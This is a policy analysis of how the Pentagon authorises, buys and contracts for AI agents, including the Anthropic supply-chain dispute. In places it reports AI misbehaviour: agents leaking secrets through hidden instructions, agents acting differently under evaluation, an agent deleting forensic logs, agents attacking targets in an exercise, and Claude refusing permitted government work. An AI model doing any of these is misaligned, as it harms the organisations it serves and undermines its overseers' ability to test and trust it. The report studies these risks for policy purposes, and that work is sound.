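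In the next step, testing, an assessor in Carroll's hypothetical example has one or two weeks to read the documents, interview staff and check the configuration. Real assessments range from a telephone call to a physical inspection. Few assessors understand all of the paperwork, the mission and how AI models fail, so they may complete a checklist without finding the risks.

Even an expert would have trouble assessing an agent, because it can respond differently to the same prompt. If one kind of hidden instruction makes the agent leak a secret once in every 200 attempts on average, an assessor who tries it 50 times has a 78% chance of seeing no leak. The assessor would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A computer can run 600 tests quickly, but the staff needs tests for each kind of task and attack, and an enemy may use an attack that the assessor left out. The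 agencies add that some agents behave differently when they are being evaluated.

Finally, the official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An authorisation can last up to three years, though many are shorter. A sensible official might let the planning staff's agent read the deployment files only if a person approves every message it sends, and could also make the authorisation expire when the model changes.

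### New models and homemade agents

After signing, the official is supposed to review significant changes, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. This vagueness matters more under Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new models. If a supplier releases a model every three months, a three-year authorisation will cover a dozen of them, but only the first will have gone through the original tests. A new model can change how the agent behaves on every task without changing its permissions or most of its paperwork.

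Agents that staff build themselves cause a different problem. An authorisation covers a combination of people, procedures and technology used for a particular mission, so the same software normally needs a new authorisation when a different office uses it for something else. Applying this rule literally to the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil would overwhelm the officials who grant authorisations. But a single authorisation for the whole platform can't take account of what each agent does with its office's files.

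One compromise would be to let the platform's authorisation cover agents that only read what a user uploads, and to require a separate review for any agent that can send messages or change records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and blocking all others from the network. A register would help the Pentagon find an agent's owner after something went wrong, though it wouldn't make the agent safe.

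Continuous authorisation deals with some of these changes. The official approves the process developers use to write, test and release software, and later updates that pass the tests can go out without a new decision. The Air Force's software unit Kessel Run set up an early version in 2018. The Pentagon's 2024 criteria require constant monitoring, active defence against intruders and security checks throughout development.

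This suits a changing model much better than an authorisation signed every three years. The planning staff's developers could run the same 600 attacks against each new model and keep the old one if the new one did worse. But the checks cover only changes that pass through the developers, and an officer who rewrites an agent's instructions or connects it to another folder may change its behaviour just as much. Continuous authorisation also does little to speed up a first authorisation, as Carroll points out.

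The Pentagon announced a broader reform in September 2025, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is supposed to replace fixed checklists with automation, continuous monitoring and a smaller set of critical controls. Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, had called the existing authorisations "stupid" and "archaic". Her office also issued a guide in 2025 to tailoring the process for AI systems. Carroll thought in August 2026 that it was too early to say whether the construct worked, and expected it to help cloud software most. New AI systems that run on equipment in the field might benefit much less.

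### Where the time goes

Carroll looked for official figures on how long authorisations take and found none. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said the process can take two years, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. A cybersecurity firm found that some of its 20 projects took up to three years. Such figures are hard to compare because programme managers count from the day of the contract, while officials count from the day a complete file arrives.

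Practitioners told Carroll that much of the delay in a first authorisation comes before any testing. Staff spend months finding an official, getting passwords for internal websites and learning which controls that official cares about. More than half of the 20 projects lost time waiting for access to such sites.

This matters for the earlier calculation of how long a headquarters should spend on hardening. Attacking the agent and fixing its faults lowers the chance of compromise, while time spent waiting for a password adds delay without making the agent any safer. Carroll's proposal to publish the critical controls and each official's area of authority could therefore save months without removing any security tests. Skipping the tests might save only the week or two that an assessor spends on them.

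Delay can also kill people. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software problems were waiting for authorisation. The officer gave no place or date, so nobody can check the claim, but it is plausible, because a fix that removes an old position from a map protects nobody while it waits for approval. Congress has since required the Pentagon to set deadlines for these decisions and justify delays in writing, though the requirement doesn't cover the intelligence agencies.

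The Pentagon is also testing AI agents that do some of the paperwork. They could save a lot of typing, but an official might then sign a file that no person had read properly. Carroll wants to go further and have AI agents attack each system continuously, as friendly hackers do, and share the results between agencies. She concedes that the shared results would gather the weaknesses of many systems in one place and so be a valuable target. She would start with unclassified systems and permanently exclude nuclear command and control from the sharing.

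### The agencies' advice and Hegseth's orders

The five countries' cyber agencies released their guidance on agents on 30 April 2026. They divide the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Design and configuration:** someone sets it up badly, for instance by adding an outside tool without checking what the tool can reach.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody wanted.
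- **Structure:** one agent's error spreads to others that trust it.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused the harm.

An example in the guidance shows how these risks combine. An agent that installs security updates has permission to change files across a company's computers. An employee from outside the technical team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, following the order and staying within its permissions, but it deletes the evidence that investigators would need after a break-in.

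The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Until security methods improve, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

Hegseth's memorandum, which the Department of War issued less than four months earlier, sets nearly the opposite priorities. He lists authorisations, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and tells staff to approach risk "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Officials must also accept one another's authorisations more quickly. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech about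 the strategy.

The memorandum also reverses the burden of proof that least privilege places on anyone who wants data access for an agent. The Pentagon's AI office may order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from the office has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.

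The two documents don't conflict in law. The guidance is general advice, and the NSA (2026) only "encouraged" defence organisations to adopt its measures. The memorandum binds the department, but the board can't waive FISMA, so somebody still has to accept the risk. But many of the details that make an authorisation demanding, such as an official's testing methods and extra controls, come from policy, so the board could waive them and leave the official to sign with much less evidence.

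The agencies' advice and Hegseth's policy overlap in scope, and they conflict. The agencies wrote for governments as well as companies, and the NSA specifically mentioned the defence sector. Hegseth wants agents to help with targeting, which is sensitive and not low-risk. An official who followed the agencies' advice would refuse to connect the planning staff's agent to the deployment files. If the AI office had asked for those files, the official would then have a week to justify the refusal.

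A headquarters could still do much of what both the agencies and Hegseth want. The agencies recommend starting with limited access and letting an agent do more as staff gain confidence in it, and Hegseth wants small teams to try tools and report back within days. A planning staff could start using an agent on unclassified supply data this month and give it the deployment files after it had passed an attack test. But the staff couldn't obey the agencies' limit on sensitive tasks and still have the agent that Hegseth wants.

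### The Army's command software

A 2025 case shows what an authorising official can find when a supplier moves fast. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and other companies, and said it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

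On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote a memo that described it as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need to know, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three more each had over 200 that still needed examining. Chiulli thought an enemy could probably get in and stay undetected, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Chiulli also warned of data spills and complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

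Chiulli's findings concerned the whole platform rather than AI agents specifically, but an agent would make these faults worse. A person who can open every file still has to know where to look, while an agent with the same access could search all of them to answer one question. Without a log, investigators couldn't tell which files the agent had read or who had received information from it.

Anduril replied that the memo was outdated and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This may be true and still not answer Chiulli, who counted weaknesses in other companies' applications. A system with flawless code can also still let every user read everything. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army identify and reduce problems. He said most were fixed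 within days or weeks but one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' summary, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

By August 2026, the Army had addressed the problem of unvetted software more fully. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) cites officials as saying that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it joins the platform, and that teams keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. The Army had also excluded suppliers that couldn't meet its security requirements. These are substantial improvements, but the article doesn't establish whether the Army has fixed the most important fault for data spills, which was that users could see more than their jobs required.

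Both sides of the argument can use this case. Chiulli found basic faults while the system was still a prototype, so the process worked as intended. The suppliers then fixed faults while soldiers kept testing the platform, which was probably faster than waiting for a finished product. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, said that taking everything apart for security scans at the end "would take forever". But the public can judge the episode only because Breaking Defense obtained the memo.

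The Army has since committed to the platform. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer, as part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the lifetime cost. Without that schedule, the Army can't easily tell which units would have to wait if it spent another month on security.

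### AI that decides what is secret

The Pentagon also plans to use AI in the classification decisions that authorisation depends on. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which first establish that a type of information is secret. Hundreds of specially designated officials now make these decisions, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026).

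Feinberg is unusual in counting the harm that secrecy causes. He wrote that wrong classifications keep people from using vital data. The Air Force has described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, agreed that automation could help and said much of the information isn't very sensitive.

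Even if the system marked only one page in 1,000 too low, grading the whole backlog would expose 140,000 pages. People also make such mistakes, and the Air Force's description gives no error rate for comparison. But a single reference could repeat the same mistake throughout the department, whereas hundreds of officials make different ones. The department would need to correct that mistake only once, though, provided nobody outside had already read the pages.

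Wallin also raised the problem of aggregation, which a system would miss if it graded each page separately. A system that compared every page with everything already released might do better than a human official, who can't remember 140 million pages. But it would need access to an enormous collection of secrets, so it would be one of the hardest systems to authorise.

### Rules that count civilian harm

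Security authorisation is mainly meant to protect information and keep systems running. A targeting program could pass every test of its passwords, logs and code and still propose a school as a target because its database was out of date. Other rules have to provide most of the protection against that kind of error, and several of them changed in 2026.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance", ExecutiveGov reports. That guidance included a framework that required agencies to assess the benefits and risks of "high-impact" uses of AI, test them and provide human oversight. Officials could waive requirements that would seriously obstruct critical operations, so the framework allowed for the harm that delay could cause as well as the risk to people. The White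 House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) dismissed the old memorandum as a burden on adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

The new memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. How much protection remains will depend on the policies that agencies write under the assurance and accountability pillars.

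The table compares who accepts the risk under each set of rules and what they have to weigh.

| Rules | Who accepts the risk | Cost of delay | Civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon authorisation, including the 2025 construct and AI guide | A named authorising official | Congress now requires deadlines and written reasons | Only where a security failure could cause it |
| Intelligence agencies' own authorisation directives | An official with authority from the intelligence director's information chief | Not covered by those deadlines | Only where a security failure could cause it |
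| Five countries' guidance, April 2026 | Each organisation names someone | Ranked below containing risk | Covered by general advice on high-impact actions |
| Hegseth's memorandum, January 2026 | The department's leaders | Ranked above imperfect alignment | Not mentioned in the public text |
| US national-security AI framework, 2024; rescinded June 2026 | Agency heads and their AI chiefs | Could justify a waiver | Assessed for high-impact uses |
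| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | Urgent need can justify skipping a review | Considered for weapons, but mostly not for decision support |
| Britain's JSP 936, 2024 | Responsible officers in each defence organisation | Benefits count alongside harms | Yes |
| NATO's principles, 2021 | Each member state | Not addressed | Through the duty to obey the laws of war |

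JSP 936, the British defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, comes closest to a full comparison of benefits and harms, because its principles require staff to consider a system's good and bad effects on people. NATO's principles include lawfulness, reliability and traceability, but each member decides how to apply them. An allied headquarters could therefore run one agent under several national standards.

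Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires human judgement over the use of force and senior review of certain weapons before the department builds or fields them. It doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They attribute the gap to the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still decides. Davidovic's argument and the experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt that assumption.

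Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, according to New Kerala's *Trump Signs Major AI Directive for US Military, Intelligence Security Framework* (2026). An update that dealt only with weapons would leave the same gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support too. They would make one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, require a legal review of the software, and have operators check every such target carefully at each stage of targeting.

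A large command could find enough people to meet the last requirement, even at the pace of the war with Iran, if each check took five minutes. With four stages, the first day's 1,000 targets would need about 333 hours of work, or 42 officers on eight-hour shifts. Making a five-minute check useful would be harder, because reading the same outdated entry four times would not have revealed the school in Minab. Each officer would need a recent picture of the site and the authority to hold the strike until one arrived.

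## How purchasing rules and contract terms divide the risk

A buyer has to sign a contract for the planning staff's agent before an official can authorise it, and the contract limits what that official can demand later. The official can't read the supplier's test results if the contract lets the supplier withhold them, and has little time for testing if a new model has to be in use within a month. The contract also sets which uses the supplier may forbid and what the supplier owes if the agent fails.

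Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum changed purchasing rules and contract terms with three orders. The Department of War must be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as "a primary procurement criterion". The department's AI office had 90 days, until 9 April, to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", another primary criterion. The department's acquisition chief had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, which stop suppliers from forbidding lawful uses.

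### What buyers score

The 30-day rule rewards suppliers that can package, check and install a new model quickly. Hegseth justifies it by saying the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". Newer models also often resist standard attacks better, so an old one can be a security risk. But the memorandum sets no criterion for how often a model leaks data, follows a planted instruction or goes beyond its orders.

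Suppose one supplier delivers in 30 days, and its agent adds 5.5 percentage points to an operation's chance of success but has a 12% chance of compromise. Another supplier takes 90 days, and its agent adds 5 points and has a 4% chance of compromise. If a compromised agent instead lowers the chance of success by 30 points, as in the earlier calculation about delay, the faster supplier's agent adds 1.2 points on average and the slower supplier's adds 3.6. A buyer who scored only speed would choose the worse agent. These numbers are invented, and a buyer could also score resistance to attack, but the memorandum gives no reason to do so and lists testing among the things that slow the department down.

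The department has found it hard to move this fast. It announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, but ChatGPT didn't reach GenAI.mil until 31 August, more than six months later. That delay isn't a fair measure of the 30-day rule, because a supplier's first product needs contract and security work that an update may not. A fair measure would compare each model's public release date with the date staff could use it.

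Objectivity is harder to score than speed. Hegseth objects to "ideological 'tuning'" that stops a model from answering truthfully. Truthfulness matters a great deal in decision support, but a benchmark of political questions wouldn't reveal whether an agent calls a wood clear because it relied on a six-hour-old file. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that suppliers may have to consider selling the Pentagon a separate version of their product. Tests of the public version would then be less useful to a headquarters.

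In October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers templates for putting similar ideas into contracts. The templates apply an executive order against "woke AI" and the White House budget office's rules for carrying it out. Models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. If staff report an answer that seems to break these principles, the supplier has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

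The planning staff could argue that its agent broke the first principle when it called the wood clear without mentioning the age of the file. But 15 business days is three weeks, and the brigade has only ten days to reach the port, so the process might improve the next model but couldn't protect the company in the wood. The Vanguard USA points out that the budget office's rules exempt national security systems and only encourage agencies to follow them there, so the process might not apply at all.

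### Who can inspect the model, and who pays if it fails

The templates could help security more than their political purpose suggests. Buyers can ask how a supplier trained and evaluated a model and what safeguards it added. A company that resells someone else's model may have to disclose its own filters, fine-tuning and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). If an agent refuses an order, these disclosures may be a headquarters' only way to learn whether the model's maker or the reseller caused the refusal. But buyers may adapt the templates to each purchase, so one office could ask for all of this and another for very little. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that uneven use of the broad wording could also deter smaller suppliers.

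A buyer's own tests are more convincing than a supplier's documents. In March 2026 the Pentagon and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies asked companies to propose a common testing system, under the name Mystic Depot. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the system should run the same tests, including attacks and tasks for agents, on any supplier's model, and measure whether people and AI together do better than either alone. The benchmarks should cover unclassified, secret and top secret work, and be hard for suppliers to game.

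A system like this could supply the scores that Hegseth's memorandum leaves out. If the tests were ready, a buyer could run them within the 30 days and reject a model that leaked more than the last one. But the source is a request for proposals, and like the Chinese requests discussed earlier, it shows what officials wanted rather than what they have.

Buyers also need the right to connect, copy and modify what they have bought. Hegseth's memorandum requires suppliers to expose their interfaces so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. Holland & Knight expects this to make it harder for suppliers to protect their trade secrets. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon published a coherent strategy for acquiring intellectual property in military AI, then undermined it by relying on threats and punishment in its dispute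 with Anthropic.

The rules are much vaguer about who pays for damage. The budget office wants agencies to be able to end a contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a biased or untruthful model. This gives suppliers a reason to fix faults, but it doesn't undo a leak. It also wouldn't help with the agent that took an air-defence battalion's spare parts, because its output was neither untrue nor political.

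For that kind of failure, the staff would have to rely on whatever else the contract says about liability. Holland & Knight warns that "any lawful use" terms conflict with the way suppliers usually allocate risk. A company that can't forbid a dangerous use has a good reason to refuse to pay for the results. The government will then bear most of the cost, as it reportedly does for bad data in Maven. This is defensible when an officer chooses to use a tool against its maker's advice, but harder to justify when the fault lies in the model, which only the supplier can retrain.

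### The Anthropic dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years, and made similar deals with three other AI companies. Claude Gov's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

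During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company objected that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two lawsuits that followed.

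Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. His other threat was to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to meet national security needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. No American company had publicly received this label before, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

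Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions, questioned the use of its technology during active operations, and become hostile in the press. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

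Lin found little support for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic had shown that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government had not disputed this. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude can't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version without Anthropic's supervision before it goes into use. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation that Michael mentioned.

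Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The table draws on Newsmax, Lin's ruling and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
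| Reach | Pentagon contracts for national security systems | Pentagon contracts, and possibly civilian agencies after a further review |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that openly defending its contract terms does not make an American company an adversary planning sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Hegseth's order to contractors exceeded what the law allowed because it covered business unrelated to the military.

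In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the other law does not require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In his view, Anthropic was manipulating the product, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something hostile or deceptive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Otherwise, she argued, the government could label any contractor a security threat for enforcing terms the government dislikes.

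The difference between the two laws explains most, but not all, of the disagreement. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while Katsas found that it had acted because of a contract dispute. Both relied on the Pentagon's willingness to do business with the company. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal through years of Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, and concluded that the advocacy couldn't be the cause. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here". The email is strong evidence against a fear of deliberate sabotage, because an official wouldn't write that to a suspected saboteur, but it also fits well with Katsas's view that the dispute was about terms.

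On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As long as the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

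Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two days after that filing, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. According to Lin's account of the undisputed facts, the talks broke down over two much narrower limits. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

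### Are a supplier's limits a safeguard or a danger?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on a technology can endanger an operation whatever the supplier's motives. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made this argument in a brief filed in the Washington case. It does not depend on suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and Amodei is not such an official. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander whose system combined four companies' models might have to obey four sets of rules, each written by people who had never seen the operation.

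According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", which in effect describes missile defence. Lin found that Anthropic can't change an installed model, but this only partly answers the concern, because Anthropic also trains the next model. If the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each release, Anthropic gets frequent chances to change how they behave. Testing would catch an outright refusal to plan air defence but, as with rare leaks, could easily miss a refusal that happens once in 1,000 orders.

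There is some evidence that Claude has refused government work. In 2025 it turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that a safeguard designed for the public can interfere with official work, but it is poor evidence that the military version would fail in combat.

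The best argument for Anthropic's side is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea. The law doesn't specify how accurate a model must be before someone lets it choose whom to kill. The company that trained the model has seen how it fails, while a buyer may have had only a few weeks to test it. A contract also stays in force when policy changes. The president can order a new directive on autonomous weapons, as Trump did in June, but changing a contract requires the supplier's agreement.

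A contract term is a weak safeguard, though, if nobody can check that the customer obeys it. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and, by its own evidence, can't enforce its terms technically. It would learn of a violation only from the department's lawyers or a leak. The same facts make the limits less dangerous than Michael claimed. If an officer broke the terms in an emergency, the model would still run, and any contract dispute would come afterwards.

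Limits trained into the model are different, because they take effect whatever the officer decides. A contract could deal with them separately by requiring the supplier to list every task its model has been trained to refuse, give notice before adding another, and keep the previous version available if the new one fails a test. The October templates already let buyers ask about safeguards, so this would need little new paperwork. These terms would address Katsas's concern without settling whether Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons. Lin found nothing in the record showing which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The Washington majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

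Neither of Anthropic's two limits would stop the planning staff's agent from drafting courses of action or proposing targets for a person to approve. But if an officer approves each proposed strike after a five-second glance, Anthropic might call the result autonomous warfare while the Pentagon might call it decision support. For such a limit to be effective, the supplier would have to define the human's role, for instance by requiring that the officer can see the evidence and has time to reject the strike.

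OpenAI's terms make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. In July the company said that its defence contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these terms are stricter than what Anthropic wanted. If they bind the Pentagon, it has accepted limits from OpenAI that it called intolerable from Anthropic, but they add little protection if they only restate existing law. Amodei took the second view in an internal memo that leaked in March, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the work Anthropic lost.

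### Depending on a few suppliers

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent (2026) lists them in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The choice of models is narrower than this list, because Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are mainly cloud providers and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, though some of them also make models. GenAI.mil offers three families of models, from Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

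Claude's removal shows how hard it is to replace a supplier. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave offices 180 days, until 1 September, to take Anthropic's products off their systems. Ten days after that deadline, officials were still preparing to finish moving classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Meanwhile, after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, the Pentagon had relied on Claude in combat against Iran, presumably because there was no quick substitute.

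Hegseth's demand for exposed interfaces should make the next replacement easier. But an agent's instructions, tools and limits are tuned to one model, and a new model may respond to them differently. Suppose a command has 20 agents, and a team needs two weeks to retest each one after a model change. Four teams working in parallel would need ten weeks. The command could save some of that time by keeping a second model tested and ready, but it would have to pay for both.

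This dependence supports both sides' arguments. With only a few suppliers, one company's restrictions affect more of the force, which helps the Pentagon's case for "any lawful use". But the Pentagon also loses more when it excludes a supplier. It had four leading AI companies under contract in 2025 and lost one of them over two uses. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon had other ways to pursue those uses.

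The dependence also gives the Pentagon less bargaining power than its budget suggests. Its $200 million agreement with Anthropic was small for a company whose reported valuation passed $900 billion within months of the ban, so losing it would hardly have forced Anthropic to give in. A label that makes other companies drop Claude is a much bigger threat, and Anthropic's executives have said it could cost billions of dollars.

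That threat reaches well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review points out that under the Washington ruling, the government could apply the label to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates. Contractors also don't know exactly how far the current ban extends. They are barred from using Claude "as part of the performance" of a covered contract, but it is unclear whether this includes, for example, a company-wide personnel program that contains Claude, so some may remove it everywhere to be safe.

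### Congress

Congress had written security rules for military AI before Hegseth signed his memorandum. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days (section 1512). Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to include it in its contract rules. The framework must cover dangers such as poisoned training data and stolen models. The department was due to send Congress a progress report in June 2026. Under section 1533, a new team must produce a common way of assessing AI models by June 2027.

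These duties fill some of the gaps in the memorandum's criteria, and because they are in a statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But buyers began scoring speed in 2026, and the common assessment method isn't due until the middle of 2027. By then, a supplier that releases a model every three months will have sold the Pentagon several models that never went through it.

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would put duties on the suppliers themselves. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to tell the department who can access their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), how they protect the weights, and whether the models have evaded safeguards or taken unprompted actions. They would have to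 confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of determining that they were material.

If the bill had been law in July, when agents in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise attacked real targets, it might have required their makers to warn the Pentagon once they knew about the attacks. Such a warning would be more useful to an authorising official than a launch-day safety score. But the seven days start only when the company decides a problem is material, so it could delay the warning. The threshold also exempts smaller suppliers, although their agents can leak as much as a large company's if they have the same access.

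The bill is about suppliers' security, so it would do little about mistakes commanders make when using their products. Banks presented it as protection against adversaries who want to steal American technology, while Gillibrand spoke of deployment "without commonsense guardrails". Their shared interest may help the bill pass. The bill also doesn't address the central question in the Anthropic dispute, since a company could report everything on time and still have to accept any lawful use.

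### A European comparison

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon "could not take this shape" in Europe. Under the European Union's 2009 directive on defence procurement, a ministry may exclude a company it considers too unreliable to trust with national security, and it may rely on secret evidence. But the exclusion applies to a particular contract. The directive doesn't let the ministry order every other contractor to stop doing business with the company, which is what Hegseth tried to do.

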